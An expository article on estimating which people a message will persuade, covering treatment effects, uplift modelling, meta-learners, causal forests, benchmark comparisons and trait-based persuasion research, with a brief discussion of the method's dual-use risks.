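# Estimating Which Users Are Most Persuadable, and the Dual-Use Risk of Knowing It

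## What it means for a person to be persuadable

Persuadability is how much a given message changes a given person's belief or behaviour, compared with not receiving it. Direct marketers estimate it to avoid spending money on customers who would buy anyway. Political campaigns use it to look for voters whom a call or visit might move, and companies whose AI systems talk with the public can try to work out which users a piece of advice or a sales pitch would sway. The estimate is usually a persuadability score, a number used to rank people by their expected response to a message. Persuadability is difficult to estimate mainly because it compares two outcomes for the same person, who cannot both receive the message and not receive it.

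### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

A company might want its users to switch to a safer login that asks for a code from their phone as well as a password. Y(1) is what a user does if a message urging the change appears on the screen, and Y(0) is what the same user does if no message appears. Each is 1 if the user signs up and 0 if not. The treatment effect for that user is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the message causes the user to sign up, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it deters a user who would otherwise have signed up. If the outcome is a belief, Y can be a position on a scale, and the effect is then a number of points.

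Paul Holland gave this obstacle its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference," in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). An observer can see a person's outcome with the message, Y(1), or without it, Y(0), but never both. Trying one condition and then the other works for a light switch, as Holland pointed out, because everyone accepts that the room has not changed in between. But a user who ignored the message last week has changed, at least by having seen it, and no test can prove that nothing else about them changed.

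Asking people for their opinion before and after a message has the same problem. In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025), researchers recorded people's views on an 11-point scale, gave them an argument for the other side, and asked again. About 30% of the attempts succeeded, and in around 11% people's answers moved away from the argument. The researchers also asked 500 people the question twice without giving them an argument, and could not distinguish the 11% from measurement error. Some people choose a different answer the second time even without an argument, so any one person among the 30% may not have been persuaded.

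A message's average effect can be estimated even though its effect on any one person cannot be observed. The average treatment effect over a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E denotes the mean. This equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so the two means can be estimated from different people. If users are randomly assigned to see the message or not, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their sign-up rates estimates the effect. The method also requires that one user's message not affect other users' behaviour. This assumption would fail if colleagues forwarded the message to one another.

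The same subtraction works within a group. Let X stand for the features a company has recorded about its users, such as age or past purchases. The conditional average treatment effect is

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the mean treatment effect among people who share the features x. A persuadability score is an estimate of this quantity, which statistical models can compute from a trial's results. The score attaches to a person, but what it describes is the average of everyone who looks like that person in the data.

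### Three groups and a login message

Suppose the company has 30,000 users and sorts them into three groups of 10,000 by their recorded features. It shows the login message to a random half of each group.

| Group | Sign-up with the message | Sign-up without it | Effect (CATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 4% | +8 points |
| B | 30% | 29% | +1 point |
| C | 50% | 52% | −2 points |

The average treatment effect is a little over 2 points, so showing the message to everybody would bring 700 more sign-ups than showing it to nobody. Showing it only to groups A and B would bring 900 more. Group C is the most likely of the three to sign up, but the message makes its 10,000 members less likely to do so. A company that chose its audience by likelihood of signing up would therefore contact them first.

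These figures represent the true rates. In a real trial of this size, chance could shift the measured effect in group B or C by about two points either way. An analyst would trust the result for A, could not tell whether the message had any effect in B, and would want a second trial before concluding much about C. Statisticians call real differences between people in the size of the effect "heterogeneity", to distinguish them from differences due to chance.

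### Four types of responder

With a yes-or-no outcome, a person can respond to a message in only four ways. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Targeted Advertising* (Chickering and Heckerman, 2013) describes them for a Microsoft mailing that offered internet subscriptions to people who had registered Windows 95. *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper from Stochastic Solutions, uses the names that are now common: persuadables act only if contacted, sure things act either way, lost causes never act, and sleeping dogs act only if left alone. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) calls the last group "do-not-disturbs". A seller who sends a letter to a lost cause wastes the postage, and one who sends a letter to a sleeping dog also loses a sale.

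Every observation fits two of the four types. A user who saw the login message and signed up is either a persuadable or a sure thing. One who saw it and did not sign up is either a lost cause or a sleeping dog. Among users who never saw it, those who signed up are sure things or sleeping dogs, and those who did not are persuadables or lost causes. Chickering and Heckerman thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever identify an individual customer's type, so they estimated the make-up of groups instead.

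Even that make-up can be only partly known. The sign-up rate with the message is the share of persuadables plus the share of sure things, and the rate without it is the share of sure things plus the share of sleeping dogs. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels the sure things, so the effect equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. An effect of zero could therefore mean that the message changed nobody's decision, or that it won over as many people as it put off. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website where the click rate is 50% under each of two designs. The new design may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and every non-clicker start.

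Kallus worked out the tightest limits that the data allow. In group A the sleeping dogs cannot outnumber the 4% who sign up without the message, so they make up between 0 and 4% of the group. Adding the 8-point effect puts the persuadables between 8 and 12%. The same reasoning fills in the rest:

| Group | Persuadables | Sure things | Lost causes | Sleeping dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8–12% | 0–4% | 84–88% | 0–4% |
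| B | 1–30% | 0–29% | 41–70% | 0–29% |
| C | 0–48% | 2–50% | 0–48% | 2–50% |

Data on more users would not narrow these ranges, which already assume that the sign-up rates are known exactly. Recording more features can narrow them by splitting each group into smaller, more uniform ones. If the message put nobody off, the persuadables would be exactly 8% of A and 1% of B, but group C shows that it does put some people off. Medical statisticians face the same limit. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomised trial cannot reveal the probability that a patient benefits unless researchers make strong assumptions that they cannot test.

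Whether people have fixed types at all is also doubtful. The same person may sign up on a quiet afternoon but not on a busy one. Stochastic Solutions therefore offers a "soft" version in which each person has one probability of acting if contacted and another if not, and a persuadable is someone who is much more likely to act if contacted. Scores fit this version better, though they are still weak evidence about any one person. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an artificial example in which each person's effect depends on one recorded feature and one unrecorded feature. The two can offset each other so that the CATE is +1 for everybody, even though the effect is negative for more than a third of the individuals.

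The same randomised trial yields a different CATE for each choice of features. In another of his examples, the effect grows with one feature and shrinks with another. One company could therefore give a woman a high score while another, with different records on her, gave her a low one, and both could be right about the average effect among the people they had compared her with.

### The persuasion rate

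A small effect can mean that a message is weak, or that it had few people left to convince. Economists distinguish these cases with the persuasion rate, which *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines as P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), the proportion who act with the message among people who would not act without it. If the message puts nobody off, this equals the effect divided by the share who would not have acted without it. That is 8 out of 96, or 8.3%, in group A and 1 out of 71, or 1.4%, in group B. In group C this calculation gives a negative number, which is impossible for a proportion. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2026) shows that when the effect is negative, the data give no lower bound on the rate above zero. In group C they give no useful upper bound either.

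One group can be more persuadable than another by persuasion rate but less persuadable by raw effect. In a hypothetical fourth group, D, the message raises sign-up from 80% to 84%. The effect is 4 points, half of group A's. But only 20 people in every hundred would not have signed up without the message, and it persuaded 4 of them, so the persuasion rate is 20%, more than double group A's.

Which group appears more persuadable can depend on the measure. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence, describes an experiment by a women's clothing retailer. Sending customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months increased purchases by 5% among frequent customers and by 14% among infrequent ones. But the persuasion rate, measured by how many people bought anything at all, was higher for frequent customers, at 7.0% against 4.3%.

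DellaVigna and Gentzkow also adjust for people who never receive the message. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of the target group received it, and 80% would have voted regardless, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. However, Jun and Lee found that the commonly used formula does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population, and that a usual approximation to it can exceed 100%.

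The raw effect is the better guide for deciding whom to contact, since a hundred messages produce eight extra sign-ups in group A and four in group D. The persuasion rate is more useful for judging the message. A low rate suggests that the message needs rewriting, while a high rate with a small effect suggests that most of the audience would have signed up without it.

### What persuadability is not

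The most common mistake is to read a high persuadability score as a high likelihood of acting. Stochastic Solutions' *Uplift modelling for selling* notes that raising someone's chance of buying from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 9% to 10%. A fall from 9% to 8% is a loss, however likely the customer still is to buy. Assuming again that the message puts nobody off, it caused two-thirds of the sign-ups among group A users who saw it. In group B it caused one in thirty, although far more people there signed up.

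How persuadable a person is depends on the message, what it is compared with, and when the person sees it, so persuadability also differs from gullibility in the sense of a fixed trait that a person carries from one message to the next. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) argues that people differ rather little in how they respond to political information. He and two colleagues had some participants read a newspaper piece by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax. Democrats started out much less favourable to the idea than Republicans, but both groups moved towards it by between half a point and a point on a seven-point scale. Coppock also warns against mistaking annoyance for resistance, since an argument can shift people's views even if it makes them dislike the person making it. If he is right, a persuadability score for political messages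 has little real variation to measure.

Vulnerability is a raised chance of being harmed by influence, and the more persuadable group can be the less vulnerable one. Group A responds most to the login message and is better off for it. But suppose a betting company makes a free offer. In one group of customers, one in five accepts and loses the price of a lunch. In another, only one in a hundred accepts, but those few cannot stop gambling. A score based on acceptance rates would rank the first group higher, although the second has far more to lose. Kallus assumes that the outcome coded 1 is better for the person, so in his analysis anyone who is persuaded benefits. The same calculation applied to the betting offer would count ruined gamblers as successes.

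Message matching is the separate decision of which message to send each person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, describes "persuasion profiles", which are used to choose the style of appeal for each user based on a questionnaire or past behaviour. Choosing whom to contact depends on how much a message changes a person's response compared with no message, whereas matching depends on how much the response differs between messages. Group A might respond equally well to a warning about stolen accounts and to a promise of convenience, so it would be well worth contacting but matching would gain nothing. Matching would help with Group C, which might dislike the warning but welcome the promise.

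Knowledge of who responds is dual-use, meaning that it can be used to protect people or to harm them with little or no change. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) applies the marketers' method to a nationwide programme of home blood-pressure monitoring. Among patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start, 62.6% of those in the programme had it under control six months later, against 50.4% of similar patients outside it. A ranking by expected benefit could help a health service decide whom to enrol first. The list of group A users would help the company's security team in the same way, but it would also be useful to a thief who sends out imitations of the team's messages.

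## From a randomised trial to a score for each person

The login example started from three known groups with known sign-up rates. A real company instead has a database of users with perhaps hundreds of recorded features, and little idea which of them matter for how people respond to a message. To turn that database into persuadability scores, its analysts choose an outcome, send the message to a random subset of users, fit a model that links the results to features recorded before the message went out, and apply the model to people who weren't in the trial.

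### Setting up the trial

The outcome should be close to what the company cares about, but it also has to happen often enough to measure. The advertising company Criteo has published records of a trial with 13.98 million people, of whom 4.7% visited the advertiser's website and only 0.29% reached a "conversion", such as a purchase. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) modelled visits because conversions were rare. If half the people in a trial see an advertisement that raises the rate of each outcome by a tenth, an analyst needs about 64,000 people to detect the rise in visits and more than a million to detect the rise in conversions. But scores based on visits rank people by how much the advertisement makes them visit, and some of them may visit without buying anything.

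A computer then picks at random who gets the message. *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a textbook chapter, recommends randomising separately within categories such as customer tier or earlier activity, so that most of the heavy users don't end up in one group by chance. If people may pass the message on, randomising whole households or circles of friends is safer. Before Michigan's primary election in August 2006, researchers sent voters letters that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records. They randomised by household, which kept people in the comparison group from seeing a letter sent to someone they lived with.

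Some people never open the message. The analyst still counts them in the group that was sent it, because leaving them out would mean comparing unusually attentive users with a control group that includes both attentive and inattentive ones. The trial therefore estimates the effect of sending the message, whether or not anyone reads it. This is the effect the company needs to know, since sending is the part it controls.

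The features must be recorded before the message is shown, because the message can change anything recorded later. Suppose 2,000 users from group A take part, and half of them see the login message. Of the 1,000 who don't see it, 100 visit the security settings page and 40 of those sign up. Of the 1,000 who do, 300 visit the page and 120 of those sign up, so the message raises the sign-up rate from 4% to 12%. If the analyst gives the model "visited the settings page this week" as a feature, the model will compare visitors with visitors, 40% of whom sign up with or without the message, and non-visitors with non-visitors, none of whom sign up. It would find no effect in either group, although the message tripled sign-ups.

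### What goes wrong without randomisation

Most companies already hold records of who received earlier messages and what those people did next. But they usually chose the recipients for reasons related to the outcome. Suppose the company had shown the login message to 80% of group C, its keenest users, and to 20% of group A. Of the 10,000 people who saw it, 42.4% would have signed up, compared with 13.6% of the 10,000 who did not. The difference is almost 29 points, but the true average effect across the two groups is 3. The rest of the difference arises because the message went mostly to people who were already more likely to sign up.

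Comparing people within each group would remove this error, because the choice of recipients depended only on the group. Analysts of real records can do the same only if they know everything that influenced the choice. If a manager picked recipients partly on a hunch, the analysts cannot use the database to correct for it.

Even a randomised trial can mislead if some people had a better chance of getting the message than others and the analyst ignores this. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give an example from a trial of telephone calls urging people to vote. The researchers assigned 59,264 of almost 1.9 million people to get a call, and the chance of being assigned one varied across the sample. A simple comparison of people who were and weren't assigned a call suggests that a call raised turnout by 4 points. Once the analysis allows for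 the unequal chances, the effect is almost certainly smaller than 1 point in either direction.

The correction uses the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that a person with features x gets the message. A company running a trial sets this probability and so knows it exactly, whereas an analyst working from past records has to estimate it.

### How many people the trial needs

Take a message that is expected to raise a sign-up rate of around 30% by 2 percentage points. In a trial of N people, half of whom get the message, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical chance error) is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome at 30%, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so σ is about 0.46. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the effect has to be about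 2.8 times its standard error, which gives

N = (2.8 × 2σ / 0.02)² ≈ 16,500.

That is enough for the average effect, but a persuadability score depends on differences between people. Suppose the effect is 2.5 points in one half of the sample and 1.5 in the other. The difference is 1 point, half the size of the average effect. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large as before, because it compares four averages that each come from a quarter of the people. The trial therefore has to be four times as precise, and precision grows only with the square root of the sample:

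N = (2.8 × 4σ / 0.01)² ≈ 264,000.

Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the average effect, if the difference is half as large. Andrew Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such a difference. When the trial does find a significant difference, its estimate averages more than three times the true size. An analyst who tests twenty irrelevant features for such differences has about a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck, if the tests are independent.

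The factor of sixteen applies only when the difference is half the average effect. If the two are equal, the factor is four, and if the difference is twice the average effect, both can be detected with the same sample size. Groups A and C in the login example differ by 10 points, and about 2,000 people drawn equally from the two would be enough to detect that. But the company would have to know beforehand to compare these two groups.

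Good records on participants reduce the number of people a trial needs. In a trial in Miami, canvassers held ten-minute doorstep conversations intended to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Answers to an earlier survey and basic demographics explained 77% of the variation in attitudes among people who had a placebo conversation instead. Adjusting for this information cuts the required sample to about a quarter. Few companies can predict clicks or purchases nearly as well.

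A trial needs more people when its groups are unequal in size. The Criteo trial put 85% of people in the advertising group, and that split requires almost twice as many people as equal halves would. Companies often accept this because anyone they hold back might have bought something if they had seen the ads.

Measuring the effect separately in ever smaller groups soon requires an impractically large trial. Five yes-or-no features make 32 combinations, and detecting a 2-point effect in each of them at a 30% base rate would take more than half a million people. Analysts therefore use models, which estimate the effect for one combination of features partly from people with similar combinations.

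### One model or two

Marketers began building such models before most statisticians were interested in them. Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry presented "differential response analysis" at a credit-scoring conference in 1999, and the approach was later called uplift modelling. Statisticians and economists developed their own methods under the heading of heterogeneous treatment effects. Rößler, Guse and Schoder write in *The Best of Two Worlds* (2022) that researchers have only recently begun to bring the two literatures together.

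The oldest approach is a regression in which the effect of the message depends on the features. Let W be 1 for people who get the message and 0 for everyone else, and let A and B be 1 for members of those groups and 0 otherwise. The login example then becomes

sign-up rate = 0.52 − 0.48A − 0.23B + W × (−0.02 + 0.10A + 0.03B).

The part outside the brackets is the rate without the message, and the part inside is the CATE, which is 8 points for group A, 1 for B and −2 for C. The formula shows which features raise the score and by how much. The model fails if the effect does not fit its simple form, for instance if the message works only on middle-aged people. It also becomes unstable with many features, because each feature adds two coefficients, one for the outcome and one for the effect.

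Machine-learning methods can find more complicated patterns, but they are trained to predict observed outcomes, and nobody can observe a person's treatment effect. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, use the term "meta-learner" for a procedure that estimates treatment effects using any prediction method. Their S-learner, for "single", fits one model to everyone and treats the message as another feature. The analyst uses the model to predict a person's outcome with and without the message, and takes the difference. The T-learner, for "two", fits one model to people who got the message and another to people who did not, and subtracts the second prediction from the first.

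The single model uses all the data at once, but it tends to understate the effect. Prediction methods avoid fitting chance patterns by leaving out features that improve the prediction little, and a message usually adds little compared with past behaviour. The Miami trial had only 501 participants in its final sample, but the average effect was clear, at 0.22 on a tolerance scale with a standard error of 0.072. Even so, Künzel and colleagues found that the single model shrank almost everyone's estimated effect to near zero, because its predictions depended mostly on the earlier survey answers and very little on which conversation people had had.

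Fitting separate models to people who saw the message and people who didn't ensures that the message is taken into account, but it can produce false differences in the message's effect. Suppose the sign-up rate is 10 percentage points higher among the oldest users than the youngest, whether or not they see the message. A model fitted to many people who didn't see it estimates the full 10-point difference. A model fitted to only a few people who did see it shrinks the difference to 4 points because it has less data. Subtracting the first model's predictions from the second's then makes the message look 6 points less effective for the oldest users than for the youngest, even though it works equally well for both. Nie and Wager show that this can happen even if the message has no effect on anybody. The problem is worst when the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes. *Hybrid Meta-learners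 for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) illustrates that fitting each outcome separately can work better when the effect is as complicated as the outcomes.

The choice between a single model and two models hardly matters when there are enough people and few features. The Michigan trial had 191,243 voters in the comparison group and 38,218 who were sent the letter about their neighbours, with seven features per voter. The single-model and two-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99.

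### Predicting the effect directly

Instead of predicting two outcomes and subtracting, an analyst can give everyone in the trial a number whose average equals the effect, and train a model to predict that number. The simplest version is the transformed outcome,

Z = Y × W/e − Y × (1 − W)/(1 − e).

If half the people get the message, e is 0.5. Each sign-up then counts +2 if the person saw the message and −2 if not, and everyone who did not sign up counts 0. Of the 10,000 people in group A, 5,000 see the message and 600 of them sign up, which adds 1,200. Of the 5,000 who don't see it, 200 sign up, which subtracts 400. The total is 800, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.08, the 8-point effect. No individual has an effect of +2 or −2, but the average is right, so any ordinary prediction method can estimate the CATE from these numbers. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects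 using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) gives the general formula, which holds whenever the assignment probabilities are known.

The weakness of this method is noise. When a coin flip decides who sees the message, the split is seldom exactly even. Suppose that in group C 5,100 people see it and 4,900 do not. At the true rates, 2,550 of those who see it sign up, as do 2,548 of those who don't, so the average of Z is almost exactly zero instead of −2 points. About one split in twenty would be at least this uneven, and the error tends to be larger in small groups. In the simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the transformed outcome performed poorly.

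The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, reduces the noise by starting from predicted outcomes and correcting them. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for a person's predicted sign-up rates with and without the message. The number to be predicted is

φ = μ₁ − μ₀ + W(Y − μ₁)/e − (1 − W)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − e).

The doubly robust score is the predicted effect plus a correction for how far the person's actual behaviour differed from the prediction. With accurate predictions, the corrections average out in group C, and the answer is −2 points even with the uneven split. If μ₁ and μ₀ are both set to zero, the formula reduces to the transformed outcome. "Doubly robust" means that the average is right if either the predicted outcomes or the propensity scores are right. In a trial the propensity scores are known, so poor outcome predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it. When e is close to 0 or 1, the formula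 can divide by a very small number and give one unusual person an enormous score.

Künzel and colleagues designed their own X-learner for trials in which one side is much larger than the other. It begins with the same two models as the T-learner. For someone who saw the message, it subtracts the predicted outcome without the message from what the person did. For someone who did not see it, it subtracts what the person did from the predicted outcome with the message. Here are the values that the different methods assign to people in group A:

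| Group A user | Share of group | Transformed outcome | X-learner | Doubly robust learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the message, signed up | 6% | +2 | +0.96 | +1.84 |
| Saw the message, did not sign up | 44% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| No message, signed up | 2% | −2 | −0.88 | −1.84 |
| No message, did not sign up | 48% | 0 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Average | | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The X-learner then fits one model to the values for people who saw the message and another to the values for people who did not, and combines the two estimates. If few people saw the message, it gives most weight to the model fitted to them, because their values depend on the predicted outcome without the message, which is accurate when many participants did not see it. The gain over the T-learner can be large. If the effect is linear and the comparison group is big enough, the X-learner's mean squared error is inversely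 proportional to the number of people who got the message, so a thousand times as many people divides the error by a thousand. With one feature and outcomes that are smooth but not necessarily linear, the T-learner is only guaranteed to divide its error by a hundred for the same increase.

The R-learner of Nie and Wager predicts each person's outcome without using W, then subtracts that prediction from the actual outcome and the propensity score from W. It estimates the effect from how much the first difference changes as the second changes. In group A the predicted sign-up rate is 8%, halfway between 4% without the message and 12% with it. People who saw the message sign up 4 points more often than predicted, and their W is 0.5 above the propensity score. People who did not see it are 4 points and 0.5 below. Dividing 4 points by 0.5 gives an effect of 8 points. For one class of models, Nie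 and Wager proved that moderately accurate predictions in the first step are enough to estimate the effect almost as well as perfect ones would. This result matters most when the company did not control who got the message.

### Causal trees and forests

Another approach changes the prediction method. A decision tree divides people by one feature at a time, for example into those under and over 40, and then divides each part again. A causal tree chooses divisions that separate people with different treatment effects, rather than different outcomes as an ordinary tree does. It then estimates the effect in each final group, or "leaf", by comparing those who got the message with those who did not.

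Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, describe a common rule for choosing a split. The score for each possible split is the squared difference between the estimated effects on the two sides, multiplied by the share of people on each side. In the login example, separating group A from the others gives estimated effects of 8 and −0.5 points, so the score is 8.5² × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 16. Separating C scores about 9 and separating B less than 1, so the tree splits off A first and can then separate B from C.

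When a tree is built by testing hundreds of ways to divide a sample, some divisions will look good by luck, and estimating the effects on the same people will exaggerate the differences between groups. To prevent this, Wager and Athey use "honest" splitting, with one part of the sample used to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effects. Their causal forest averages many such trees, each built on a random subsample. They proved that, under certain conditions, its estimates converge to the true effects as the sample grows and have valid confidence intervals. They developed the method partly because they feared that researchers would search through subgroups and report only those with striking effects.

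Honest splitting also makes a tree more likely to miss the feature that matters, because the tree uses only half its data to choose divisions. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without honest splitting on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honest forests worked reasonably well where differences in the effect were small or hard to detect, but where the differences were large, they needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of the others. Widely used software packages apply honest splitting by default, but Hou and Fernández-Loría advise analysts to choose based on the evidence.

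A trial gives little information about any one person. When Singh ran a causal forest on a tenth of the Criteo data, only 1.9% of people had a confidence interval entirely above zero and 0.1% had one entirely below. For the remaining 98%, the analyst could not tell whether the advertisement made them more or less likely to visit. Ranking people was still useful, because the top fifth in Singh's ranking by single-model score accounted for 77.7% of the extra visits.

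### Whether elaborate methods beat simple ones

On real data, the elaborate methods have no consistent advantage. Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, compared the main meta-learners, causal forests and several purpose-built neural networks on 117 datasets, the largest with almost 14 million people. No method was best everywhere. The three methods that ranked highest overall were the two-model learner, the X-learner and the single-model learner, each combined with XGBoost, a standard prediction method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The single-model learner with XGBoost ranked first on real data, and the neural networks did poorly overall.

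Only five of those datasets were real, however. In the other 112, researchers had generated some or all of the outcomes by computer so that they would know the true effects, and success there was a poor guide to success on real data. That weakens much of the older evidence for the elaborate methods, because a simulation favours whichever method suits the pattern its designers put in. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026), for example, treats the X- and R-learners as strong choices on the basis of three simulation studies. They may well be, and the R- and doubly robust learners had the best average ranks on Panagopoulos's real data when he averaged across prediction methods.

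Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, avoided simulated outcomes altogether. They drew 43,200 samples from 12 large randomised trials, fitted 16 models to each, and checked the estimates against other people from the same trials. In 62% of cases the estimates were less accurate than assuming that the treatment had no effect on anyone. Where assuming the same effect for everyone was better than assuming none, only 20% of the models' estimates improved on it. Six of the sixteen models are shown here, all but the causal forest using XGBoost:

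| Method | Most accurate of the 16 | Less accurate than assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| Doubly robust learner | 1.2% | 71.4% |
| Two models | 0.5% | 76.7% |
| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| R-learner | 0.3% | 84.6% |
| Double machine learning | 0.0% | 99.0% |

The last of these is a close relative of the R-learner. Yu and Sun deliberately made the samples unrepresentative, so that people who got the treatment differed from those who did not, and the models had to correct for this difference to estimate the treatment's effect. Most companies would have an easier task, because a company analysing its own trial knows the propensity scores.

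Still, the single model also did best in Singh's comparison on the Criteo data, where assignment was close to random. It scored 0.376 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.362 for the X-learner, 0.350 for two models and 0.252 for the causal forest. The forest was trained on far less data, so its low score is weak evidence against it, and the gaps between the other three are small. The X-learner should have had an advantage because one group in the trial was much larger than the other.

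The single model probably succeeds partly because it pulls estimates towards zero, which is also why it failed in Miami. This helps when effects are small and vary little between people, but hurts when they are large or vary a lot. If Coppock is right that people differ little in how they respond to political arguments, this approach suits political messages. It would suit the login message less well, because one group responds strongly to it and another turns away.

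Benchmarks also disagree because they use different measures. Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, tested 12 methods, using measures that included the Qini curve, which marketers usually use to judge ranking. A doubly robust learner could come top on the Qini curve while having the least accurate effect estimates. On a well-known dataset about infant health, its error ran into the tens of thousands. A company that only ranks its customers might never notice, but one that compares the estimated effect with the cost of a message would make very bad decisions.

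*Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* suggests regression with interactions for small samples, two models for medium-sized balanced trials, the X-learner for unbalanced ones and causal forests for large samples with complicated effects. Given Yu and Sun's results, checking whether any of these methods beats a single average effect for everyone is more important than choosing between them. If none does, the trial gives no grounds for ranking people.

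### Scoring people outside the trial

Once the analyst has chosen a model, producing the scores is quick. The company enters each user's features, the same ones it recorded in the trial, and the model returns an estimated effect, which is the user's score. A new user with the features of group A gets a score of 0.08. If a sign-up is worth £10 and sending the message costs 50p, contacting a user pays only if the score is above 0.05, so the company would write to group A and leave the others alone. If it can afford only a limited number of messages, it sends them to the users with the highest scores.

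Some analysts skip the scores and look directly for a rule about whom to contact. *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* demonstrates this on 3,000 simulated people, for whom the best rule is to treat everyone above −0.5 on one feature. The method produced a cut-off of −0.58, which gave the right decision for 98% of the people. A manager or a regulator can check a rule this short much more easily than a forest of several thousand trees.

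Scores for people outside the trial rest on the assumption that the message affects them as it affected participants with the same features. This can fail if the participants differed from other users in ways the model leaves out. Suppose the login message raises sign-up by 12 points among group A users who joined recently and by 4 points among those who joined long ago. If the trial contained equal numbers of each, a model without the joining date gives everyone in group A a score of 8 points. But if only a quarter of the group A users outside the trial joined recently, their true average effect is 6 points.

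The remedy is to weight the trial's participants to match the wider population, here by giving recent joiners a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 1.5. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) builds such weights into the doubly robust learner and tests it on simulated populations of 15,000 people. The weights have to be based on features that the company has recorded for people both inside and outside the trial. If no recent joiners took part, weighting cannot show how the message would affect them.

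## Estimates made without a trial

Trials are slow and need thousands of people, so most estimates of who is persuadable use easier methods. A campaign may assume that political independents are open to argument. Researchers have estimated persuadability from personality questionnaires, people's writing, and language models that play the part of a person. They usually check these estimates against who changed their mind after a message, but some of those people would have changed it anyway.

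### Traits and questionnaires

In the 1950s the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Irving Janis looked for a general trait of "persuasibility" that would make someone easier to persuade on any subject. Their group found that people who changed their minds on one topic were only slightly more likely to do so on another. According to Chaiken (1980), much later research assumed that a trait affects persuasion only by changing whether people take in a message or whether they then accept it.

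The same trait can push those two steps in opposite directions, so it can rank people differently for different messages. Suppose people with low self-esteem take in a difficult argument 40% of the time and accept it in 80% of those cases, so 32% change their minds. If the figures are 70% and 60% for people with moderate self-esteem, 42% change their minds, and if they are 90% and 30% for people with high self-esteem, 27% do. People in the middle are then the most persuadable, which is the pattern Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found in 1992 when they pooled earlier studies. (They also found that people with lower intelligence scores were easier to influence.) But if the argument is so simple that 95% of every group takes it in, the results become 76%, 57% and 29%, and people with low self-esteem are the most persuadable.

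Modern questionnaires ask about susceptibility more directly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used one called StP-II in three experiments. Participants answered reasoning questions, and a chatbot then argued for a right or wrong answer. Within single experiments, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. Across all three, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded, which is a small difference. If the chatbot persuades 70% of people, a rough calculation suggests that a randomly chosen person who was persuaded will have a higher score than one who was not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the relation came from one of the scale's ten parts, "need for cognition", a disposition towards effortful thinking. People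 with more of it were harder to persuade.

General personality tests do little better. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions on two political issues, showed them a counterargument on each, and asked again. Conscientious people changed their opinions slightly less and narcissistic people slightly more, but neither result was clear on both issues. Conscientious people also rated the counterarguments as more reasonable, so whether people find an argument reasonable is a poor guide to whether it will change their opinion. Attitudes to AI may not help either. In an experiment with 274 people, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, found that neither self-reported knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would do what a chatbot urged.

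These results may be weak partly because a person who is open to one kind of appeal is not necessarily open to others. The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale gives people a separate score for each of six principles: reciprocity, scarcity, commitment, social proof, authority and liking. Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles argued in 2012 that people differ widely in how they respond to any one of these strategies, and that a strategy that works on average can put some people off. A shopper who trusts experts may be annoyed by a warning that only two items are left. Averaging the two responses into one score would hide which appeal a seller should use with this shopper.

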